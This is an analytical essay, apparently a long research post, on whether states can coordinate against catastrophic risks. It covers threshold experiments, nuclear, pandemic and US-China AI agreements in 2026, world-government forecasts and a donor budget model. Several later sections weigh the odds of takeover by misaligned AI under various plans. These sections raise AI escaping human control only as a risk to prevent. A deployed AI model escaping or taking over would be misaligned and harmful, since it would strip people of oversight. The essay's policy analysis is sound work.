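When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip beyond the first 100 lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each student, and the chip paid each of them another €0.05. An expensive chip therefore cost its buyer €1 and returned only €0.20 to that student, but it returned €2 to the group as a whole. All ten students would have done best if the group had bought 200 chips, but groups pledged about 158 on average and contributed about half of that.

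Disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore matter less than disagreement about where the danger begins. That is encouraging for cooperation on nuclear war, since governments don't need to know exactly how many people would die, but discouraging for cooperation on AI, because nobody knows how capable a system can become before humans lose control of it.

However, the uncertain loss was always at least €10, more than the €6 cost of an equal share, so the students never had to consider that the catastrophe might be harmless. Many disputes about existential risk concern that possibility. The students also couldn't gain power over one another by holding back, whereas a state might gain power over others by breaking an arms treaty. Real agreements could therefore fail even when everyone knows where the threshold is.

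Later experiments suggest that groups can cooperate despite some uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide, and their results strongly supported this. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes a separate experiment in which uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know the odds, although early signals of willingness to contribute helped. According to a review of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

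So research that narrows the range could make agreement easier. Negotiators can also set a limit themselves, such as a maximum number of warheads. Everyone can then see who has exceeded it, but exceeding it doesn't automatically cause disaster, so states still need another reason to comply. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend designing the treaty to provide that reason, and their leading example is the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

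### Great powers and threats to humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. His dissertation uses the idea of securitization, in which leaders persuade people that something threatens their survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. "Macrosecuritization" is the same process carried out on behalf of humankind rather than one nation. Sears concludes in the dissertation's abstract, which appears in the forum post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that the success of macrosecuritization depends mainly on whether the great powers are in consensus or rivalry.

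Rivalry between the most powerful states plausibly limits cooperation against extreme dangers, since these states can block almost any global measure and often own the dangerous technology. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox and signed the Montreal Protocol while they were aiming missiles at each other. Whether rivals reach a consensus depends partly on the danger, so forecasters should consider what each power would lose by an agreement as well as how well the powers are getting on.

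Other researchers emphasise how people think about the threat. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded, and link the failures to the difficulty of presenting humanity's time as limited. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers are reluctant to disarm partly because of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of its own identity. If that is right, a treaty could protect a country's military interests and still fail because its leaders see the weapons as part of its identity as a great power. Lewis-Jones, like Sears, thinks relations among the great powers must improve.

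### Agreements and declarations in 2026

New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026. No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals, for the first time in more than fifty years (Associated Press, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026). In a podcast recorded that month, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed an informal understanding that the two countries would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Ten months after the treaty expired, the two countries had not begun to negotiate a replacement.

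On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022. The five have also had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results.

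Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. President Trump has called for a three-way cap on warheads, and in May he said Xi had responded very positively. China has not accepted either proposal. The Associated Press puts China's arsenal at just over 600 operational warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A freeze would make China's inferiority permanent, while an equal cap at China's level would require the other two to scrap nearly nine-tenths of their warheads. The three would have to agree on something between these extremes while China's arsenal is growing, and Powell thinks this kind of shift in power makes promises hard to trust.

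States have made more formal progress on pandemics. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement after three years of negotiation. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The agreement could not open for signature without that annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the organization. During the negotiations, Hoffman argued that countries wanting the agreement to matter should push for sanctions, but it contains none. It also gives nobody the power to inspect laboratories for weapons work, so it does not fix the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, the lack of such inspections.

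The United States and China have recently started talking about AI again. Their first official dialogue, in May 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get chip export controls lifted. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin a new dialogue (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The two governments held the first round in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

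At their summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents that involve AI. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

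If an AI system caused an accident that looked like an attack, a quick explanation through an incident channel might prevent retaliation. This would reduce the problem of private information, at least if each side believed the other's explanation. The channel does not address the problem of commitment, because neither country has promised to limit what it builds. Neither country gives up any advantage by using the channel, so it is weak evidence that they would accept restraints that require them to give one up.

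Some experts favour modest aims. Carnegie considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable, and opposes relaxing export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues from the Chinese side for practical cooperation alongside competition. China and the United States are also organising other countries. Quartz (2026) reported that in July, 29 states signed up to a new AI organization based in Shanghai, while a rival American-led group had 35 members. Smaller groups may find it easier to agree, but two rival groups could leave the most important disagreement, between the two powers themselves, unresolved.

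### Easy cases and missing cases

States sign treaties most readily when the treaties require little of them, so a high overall success rate could be misleading. Suppose that 80% of undemanding agreements succeed but only 10% of demanding ones do, and that 90% of attempts are undemanding. The overall success rate would be 73%, but the right estimate for a demanding agreement would still be 10%.

Selection can also make treaties look worse than they are, because governments may negotiate hardest over the most stubborn problems. A disappointing result may still be better than what would have happened otherwise. Some restraint also occurs without a treaty. Nixon, for example, decided to end the American germ weapons programme before the convention that banned such weapons.

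The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that an agreement worked. Suppose nuclear war had a 1% chance of starting each year, and arms control halved it. The chance of avoiding war for fifty years would be 78% with arms control and 61% without it. Fifty years without war would therefore be only about 1.3 times as likely with arms control, which is far too small a difference to show whether it worked. The evidence is even weaker for extinction, because anyone who looks back at history belongs to a humanity that survived, however careless its governments were.

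Humanity has never faced a superintelligent AI system or a virus designed to kill everyone, so there is no past success rate for agreements about either. The closest precedents involve technologies that were militarily useful and hard to inspect, and they are discouraging. But there are few of them, and governments' attitudes can change quickly after a scare. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. A serious accident involving AI or biological weapons, if humanity survived it, might similarly make a treaty much more likely than the record suggests.

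## What forecasts of governance say and how they should change the division of effort

Past treaties include few close precedents, so a donor who wants to estimate the probability of coordination needs other evidence. Some writers have argued from very long historical trends, and forecasters have given numerical estimates. Neither source is precise, but a donor may not need much precision if a change in the forecast should change the budget only slightly.

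### The trend towards larger states

Bostrom relies on a trend towards larger political units, which Robert Wright explains in his book *Nonzero* (1999). Wright argues that new technologies, such as writing and money, keep giving strangers more ways to gain from cooperating, and that societies organised to take advantage of this tend to outgrow or absorb the others. Assadi points to a similar trend in biology. The most complex organisms were once single cells. Simple multicellular animals such as sponges came later, followed by animals with specialised parts and then social species such as ants and wolves. If the highest level of organisation keeps rising in human history too, the trend would end in a world government.

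But no organism has ever included all of life, just as no state has ever ruled the whole world, and units can keep growing for a very long time without merging into one. Growth has not been steady either. *U.S. Hegemony* (2025) describes regional systems in which hierarchies repeatedly rose and collapsed. After each collapse, there was a gap of varying length before the old regime revived or a new one replaced it. Even chiefdoms went through such cycles, long before there were empires.

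The last hundred years fit the trend badly if we measure it by the size of states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. The British Empire ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people around 1920, while India, the most populous state today, has about 18%. The fit is better if we count trade agreements and international organisations, but these are much weaker than a government.

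The best reply to the argument from history, which Assadi makes, is that a world government used to be impossible. No Roman emperor could have governed Peru, so Rome's failure to unite the world is weak evidence of what a state with satellites and instant communication could do. This reply weakens the argument, but it also leaves very little history to learn from, since governments have had fast worldwide communication for only about 150 years.

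In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt bases his forecast on a mechanism rather than an extrapolation. He argues that people and groups struggle for recognition as equals, and fight when others refuse it. Rivalry between states makes weapons increasingly destructive, so these fights become harder to bear. He therefore argues that any world order will be unstable until it gives everyone recognition and security. Wendt expects states to move from merely coexisting to sharing rules, then settling disputes peacefully, then defending one another, and finally forming a common monopoly on legitimate force.

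If Wendt is right, a world tyranny would not last, because the people it refused to recognise would keep resisting it, and this would answer much of the case against world government. But resentment doesn't guarantee successful resistance, especially against a regime with very good surveillance. Destructive weapons can also preserve separate states, since a country with nuclear weapons is hard to absorb. And the war that was supposed to lead people to unite might kill everyone.

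Even if none of these objections holds, Wendt's argument predicts where history will end up but not when, and he accepts that the speed and route depend on events. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro extrapolated the long fall in the number of independent political units and got a date of about 2300. Neither prediction is much help to someone choosing what to fund this decade.

Political unity may also come suddenly, after a long period in which it seems hopeless, rather than through a smooth trend. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa. They would probably have compared the prospects of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. He also notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump by a country that already had 15% could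 leave it with nearly all of world output. Bostrom adds that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that another terrible war might speed up unification.

### What forecasters say

The clearest numerical forecast of a world government comes from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public. By late 2024, 145 people had answered its question *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* The community forecast was 6%, with roughly the middle half of forecasters between 2% and 16.7%. A later copy of the question showed 7% from 147 forecasters.

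This doesn't contradict Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, which has no deadline. If the chance per year stayed constant, a 6% chance over 75 years would take more than 800 years to reach 50%.

The question's wording matters at least as much as the number. A world dictatorship would count, so the 6% includes the outcome that opponents of world government fear most. A government that ruled everyone except the Russians would also count, even though Russia would still have thousands of nuclear warheads. A treaty that ended every arms race but left today's states in place would not count. So 6% is a poor estimate of the chance of coordination in the earlier worked example. It could be much too low, because it leaves out strong multilateral coordination, or too high, because some world governments wouldn't make anyone safer.

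Some people who have proposed a major agreement on AI have also estimated its chances. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. It presents this course, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction, though it calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Its authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives a range of 3–15% across five of the six authors.

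The two ranges may differ because "something like it" covers more outcomes. The estimates also change quickly. Lawfare mentions in the introduction to its interview with Kokotajlo that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. The five forecasters wrote the same document, so their estimates are not independent, and they may overrate their own proposal, in which case the true figure is lower still. But they all think a race is more likely than their plan, so they are at least not presenting the plan as the probable outcome.

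### How far to trust a number for 2100

Most people who forecast the politics of 2100 will never find out whether they were right. Scoring gives them little reason to be careful, and for some questions it gives them a reason to report a probability they don't believe. A comment on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking remark that the best strategy for a Metaculus question on human extinction is to give the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to collect points if humanity dies out. The commenter thinks that some forecasters take this seriously and that others are flippant about long-range questions.

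A question about world government has a milder form of the same problem. If humanity dies out before 2100, nobody will score the forecasts, so forecasters may be answering as if survival were certain. Someone who thinks extinction is likely would have to lower the forecast probability before using it.

One proposed remedy is to break a long forecast into short ones. Forecasters could predict what other forecasters will say in five years, and those forecasters could do the same, so that everyone gets a score within their lifetime. This rewards people for anticipating how opinion will change, but it doesn't help if opinion stays wrong until 2100.

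The best evidence on real long-range forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied political prediction since the 1980s. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

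Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it better than generalists did, but specialists did no better than generalists at predicting borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where expertise hadn't improved shorter forecasts. So expert forecasts of politics over decades have some value, at least on some topics.

The forecasting results support very little about whether there will be a world government by 2100. The longest forecasts covered 25 years, about a third of the time between 2024 and 2100. Forecasters also had base rates to start from, because countries had already acquired nuclear weapons and changed their borders many times, but nobody has ever formed a world government. When change is rare, a forecaster can score well by always predicting no change, which doesn't help someone who wants to know when change will happen. And if expertise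 didn't improve forecasts about borders, it may not help with the much larger question of whether borders will stop mattering.

The outcome won't settle who was right either. Suppose one forecaster gives a world government by 2100 a 2% chance and another gives it 17%. If there is no world government in 2100, the first will have given that result a 98% chance and the second 83%, so it favours the lower forecast by a factor of less than 1.2. A long record of scored forecasts can show that a person is reliable, but no one can build such a record from forecasts a century ahead.

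A sensible donor would therefore consider any estimate between about 2% and 20% reasonable for the chance of a formal world government this century, and would distrust estimates given to a decimal place.

### How a forecast moves a budget

Suppose a donor can fund two kinds of work. The first, such as tools for verifying compliance, is useful only if states reach an agreement, while the second, such as defences that a treaty would make unnecessary, is useful only if they don't. Let p be the chance of agreement, and let a and b measure how valuable the first and second kinds of work are when they are useful. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to the first kind.

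Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending on one kind of work adds the same amount of good. The donor then wants to make this as large as possible:

p × a × ln(x) + (1 − p) × b × ln(1 − x)

At the best division, the last dollar does equal expected good in both places, so pa/x = (1 − p)b/(1 − x). Solving for x gives:

x = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the two kinds of work are equally valuable when they are needed, the share simply equals the probability. A 10% chance of agreement means 10% of the budget. If the work for an agreement is three times as valuable when its case arises, a rise in the chance from 10% to 20% moves its share from 25% to 43%:

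| Chance of agreement | Share if a is a third of b | Share if a = b | Share if a = 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| 6% | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured a or b for work like this. But the table shows that the payoffs matter as much as the forecast. If one donor thinks agreement has a 6% chance and verification tools are three times as valuable, and another thinks agreement has a 10% chance and the payoffs are equal, the first should spend more on the tools. It might be more useful to find out whether the tools would work than to argue about whether the chance is 6% or 10%.

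A moderately wrong forecast also does little harm. Suppose the payoffs are equal, the true chance is 20%, and the donor believes it is 10%. In this model, the mistake does as much harm as losing about 4% of the budget. If the true chance is 10% and the donor believes it is 1%, the mistake is equivalent to losing about 13%. It is much worse to spend nothing on a case that may well arise, because the first few dollars spent on a case are the most valuable.

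This reassuring result depends on assuming logarithmic returns. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the donor should put everything into whichever kind of work had the higher expected payoff. With a = 3b, the donor would switch at a 25% chance of agreement. An increase from 10% to 20% would therefore leave the allocation unchanged, while an increase from 20% to 30% would move the entire budget. The returns on real work probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A laboratory that needs $10 million before it can build anything doesn't have logarithmic returns at $1 million.

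The formula also describes a whole field's budget better than a single donor's. If the right share for verification is 25% and the field spends 5% on it, a small donor who believes the formula should give only to verification. Copying the ideal division would send most of the donor's money to work that already gets too much.

Here, p should be the probability of a deal that limits what data centres do, because inspection tools for data centres are useful only under such a deal. A hotline or a joint declaration is more likely, but neither needs inspectors. Evidence that a hotline has become more likely should therefore change the budget for these tools only if it also makes limits more likely. Research on inspections can make limits more likely, and the tools themselves may too. The formula omits this effect because it holds p fixed, so it understates the tools' share of the budget.

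### Work that pays either way

Some measures are useful whether or not states agree. Suppose a donor adds one such robust measure to the example, with a = b, and it does half as much good as the specialised work does in its own case. The same method gives it a third of the budget. If agreement has a 10% chance, about 7% goes to work that is useful only with an agreement and 60% to work that is useful only without one. If the chance rises to 20%, those shares become 13% and 53%, and the robust measure still gets a third. Because that share doesn't depend on the chance of agreement, a donor who distrusts every forecast can fund the robust measure first.

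Work that is useful with or without an agreement has a large advantage over work that depends on an unlikely one. If the chance of agreement is 10%, a robust measure only has to be a tenth as useful as a verification tool would be under an agreement to deserve the same funding. Tracking advanced AI chips is a plausible example, because governments would need it for a treaty and also to enforce their own export controls.

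The forum essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for such measures by planning across several possible futures and finding the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions. Its main example is a report that favours building an "off switch" for dangerous AI development, followed by an international halt. Counting conditions is a good start, but it can mislead because some conditions are much likelier than others. A plan that needs three independent conditions, each 90% likely, has a 73% chance of success, which is far better than a plan that needs only one condition that is 10% likely.

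A measure can also be robust in one respect and dangerous in another. The power to monitor and stop AI projects would help a government enforce a treaty or deal with a domestic emergency, but it would help a would-be dictator too.

Winter and Bullock (2026) make a related proposal for governments in *Radical Optionality*. They advise against heavy regulation of AI in the short term, but want governments to build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They argue that this needn't slow innovation much. The approach suits someone who is unsure how dangerous AI is and expects to learn more before it is too late to act. If governments get no clear warning, or don't act on one, they may never use that capacity.

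### Waiting to learn

If a donor will soon know whether states are going to agree, it may be worth holding money back, especially when the outcome is in doubt. In the model with equal payoffs, a donor who thinks agreement has a 50% chance would do better to give up almost half the budget to learn the outcome first than to divide the whole budget without knowing it. If the chance is 10%, it would be worth giving up as much as 28% of the budget, and if it is 1%, only about 5%.

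This assumes that the work takes no time. Verification tools may need years of research, and a chance to use them could pass before they are ready. Suppose that each year has a 5% chance of a political opening for an agreement, only the first opening counts, and the tools take four years to develop. If work starts now, there is about a 22% chance that the opening comes within the next ten years but after the tools are ready. If work starts three years from now, the chance is only 10%.

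Slow work toward an agreement has to begin while agreement still looks unlikely, but work that money can buy quickly can wait. Masks are easy to order if a factory already exists, whereas money can't quickly buy a trusted way to inspect a rival's computers or people who have spent years learning to negotiate about them.

*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, another forum essay, applies this to AI. Its author expects a hurried period in which governments have to put together an interim deal, making fast choices that are hard to reverse. Money and attention will be plentiful then. Researchers who prepare beforehand have far fewer resources, but their work could shape those choices. The author doesn't think the scramble is about to start and wants people working on verification and security to use the time to prepare.

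Acting early risks producing tools that go out of date. An inspection method designed for today's chips, for example, may be useless for the next generation. The best early investments are probably those that stay useful when the details change, such as trained people and methods that don't depend on one type of hardware.

### A treaty that nobody is ready to sign

The most detailed example of work done in advance is a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

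The draft limits the amount of computation that developers can use to train an AI system, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, and training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Several existing models used more than the upper limit, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the inspections.

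They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause on others, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So they would start diplomacy with these two governments and expect them to bring in nearly everyone else. At first, only those two would sit on the council that runs the agreement, because the agreement is easier to change with fewer parties.

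For now, they divide the work into immediate steps that different groups can take, a staged route to the full agreement, and ways of finding the world's AI chips. They want measures ready for when leaders become interested. They also warn that delay could make the agreement impossible to verify, as chips spread and algorithms improve. The term a in the budget formula would then fall over time, and the tools may no longer work by the time the odds improve.

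This is a reasonable use of a small team even if the chance of agreement is only a few per cent, because writing a treaty costs little. The same argument doesn't extend to most of the money in AI safety, because building and testing the inspection equipment costs more. Kokotajlo's team thinks the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, which is a small sum for a government but an enormous one for a charity.

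### Plans for different amounts of political will

Other researchers plan for several levels of political will at once. In a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk*, Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research researcher who co-wrote *AI 2040*, described four. With enough will for a strong international agreement, the world could slow down for years and invest heavily in safety. With less, the American government might protect its companies' lead and use the time for safety. With still less, only the leading company would use its lead of a few months for safety. At the lowest level, a small group inside a company that isn't very concerned about the risk would do whatever it could with limited resources.

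*AI 2040* uses similar letters for somewhat different plans. Hamamoto reports the authors' odds for each:

| Plan | Where the effort goes | Authors' odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Verifying a slowdown agreed with China, and open safety research | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotaging Chinese AI to gain time, and spending that time on safety | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | 8–25% |
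| C | Safety work by the leading company, at the cost of part of its lead | 10–20% |
| D | Racing at nearly full speed, with as little as 1% of resources for safety | 25–50% |

Another option, Plan S, would halt the development of more powerful AI indefinitely. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect the halt to collapse eventually. The race would then restart from a worse position because less safety research would have been done.

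The forecasts give a donor reason both to make Plan A more likely and to improve the odds under Plan D. Eli Lifland and his coauthors most want Plan A but most expect Plan D. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25% chance under Plan D, though he is not at all confident in the exact figures. Taken at face value, they mean that moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points. Raising the chance of success under Plan D from 25% to 26% would add between 0.25 and 0.5 points, depending on how likely Plan D is.

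So one point of political progress is worth roughly one to two points of technical progress in the feared race. Neither is clearly more valuable, and which one a particular person should work on depends mostly on what they are good at. A specialist in secure hardware can do more for verification than for a company's safety team. Someone inside a leading company may be among the few people who can improve its behaviour under Plan D.

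Kokotajlo's advice to listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast follows this division. He wants people who understand hardware to build and test verification devices, including equipment that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. He wants people in policy to work on chip tracking, whistleblower protection and expertise within government. He also suggests limiting how companies use their computing power, for example by requiring them to use 80% of it to serve customers, which would leave 20% for research and development.

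Most of his policy list would help even if China never agreed to anything, and the team has since moved further in that direction. In *AI 2040*, serious domestic regulation comes after an international deal. Hamamoto reports that by August 2026 the team thought it might be better to regulate American companies first and expand from there. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If he is right, work that seemed to need an agreement can start to help without one, and a low probability of agreement is a much weaker reason against doing it. If he is wrong, the United States would lose some of its lead and might have less to offer in a negotiation.

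AI might lead to world government, which is a further reason to act before anyone knows how politics will turn out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build human-level AI could grow into a world government. It tentatively concludes that a government should lead such a project, because nobody designed or tested companies' internal rules for governing political power. The 6% on Metaculus is no reason to ignore this, since even a small chance that a particular organisation ends up ruling the world could justify paying a few lawyers and political scientists to work on its constitution.

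People who think an agreement is equally likely can still divide their effort very differently. In AI Futures Project's discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter accepts that political will is lacking but wants most effort to go into preparing for a sudden surge of it. He calls this "playing to our outs", a phrase from card games for planning around the few cards that could still win. He also puts the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98% if AI research continues roughly as it has.

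He thinks b in the budget formula is close to zero. If nothing works without an agreement, all effort should go to preparing for one, however unlikely it is. Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 55%, while Kokotajlo puts it at 10%. Greenblatt therefore has much more reason to think safety work can succeed during a race, although the two give almost the same odds, 28% and 30%, that the race will happen.
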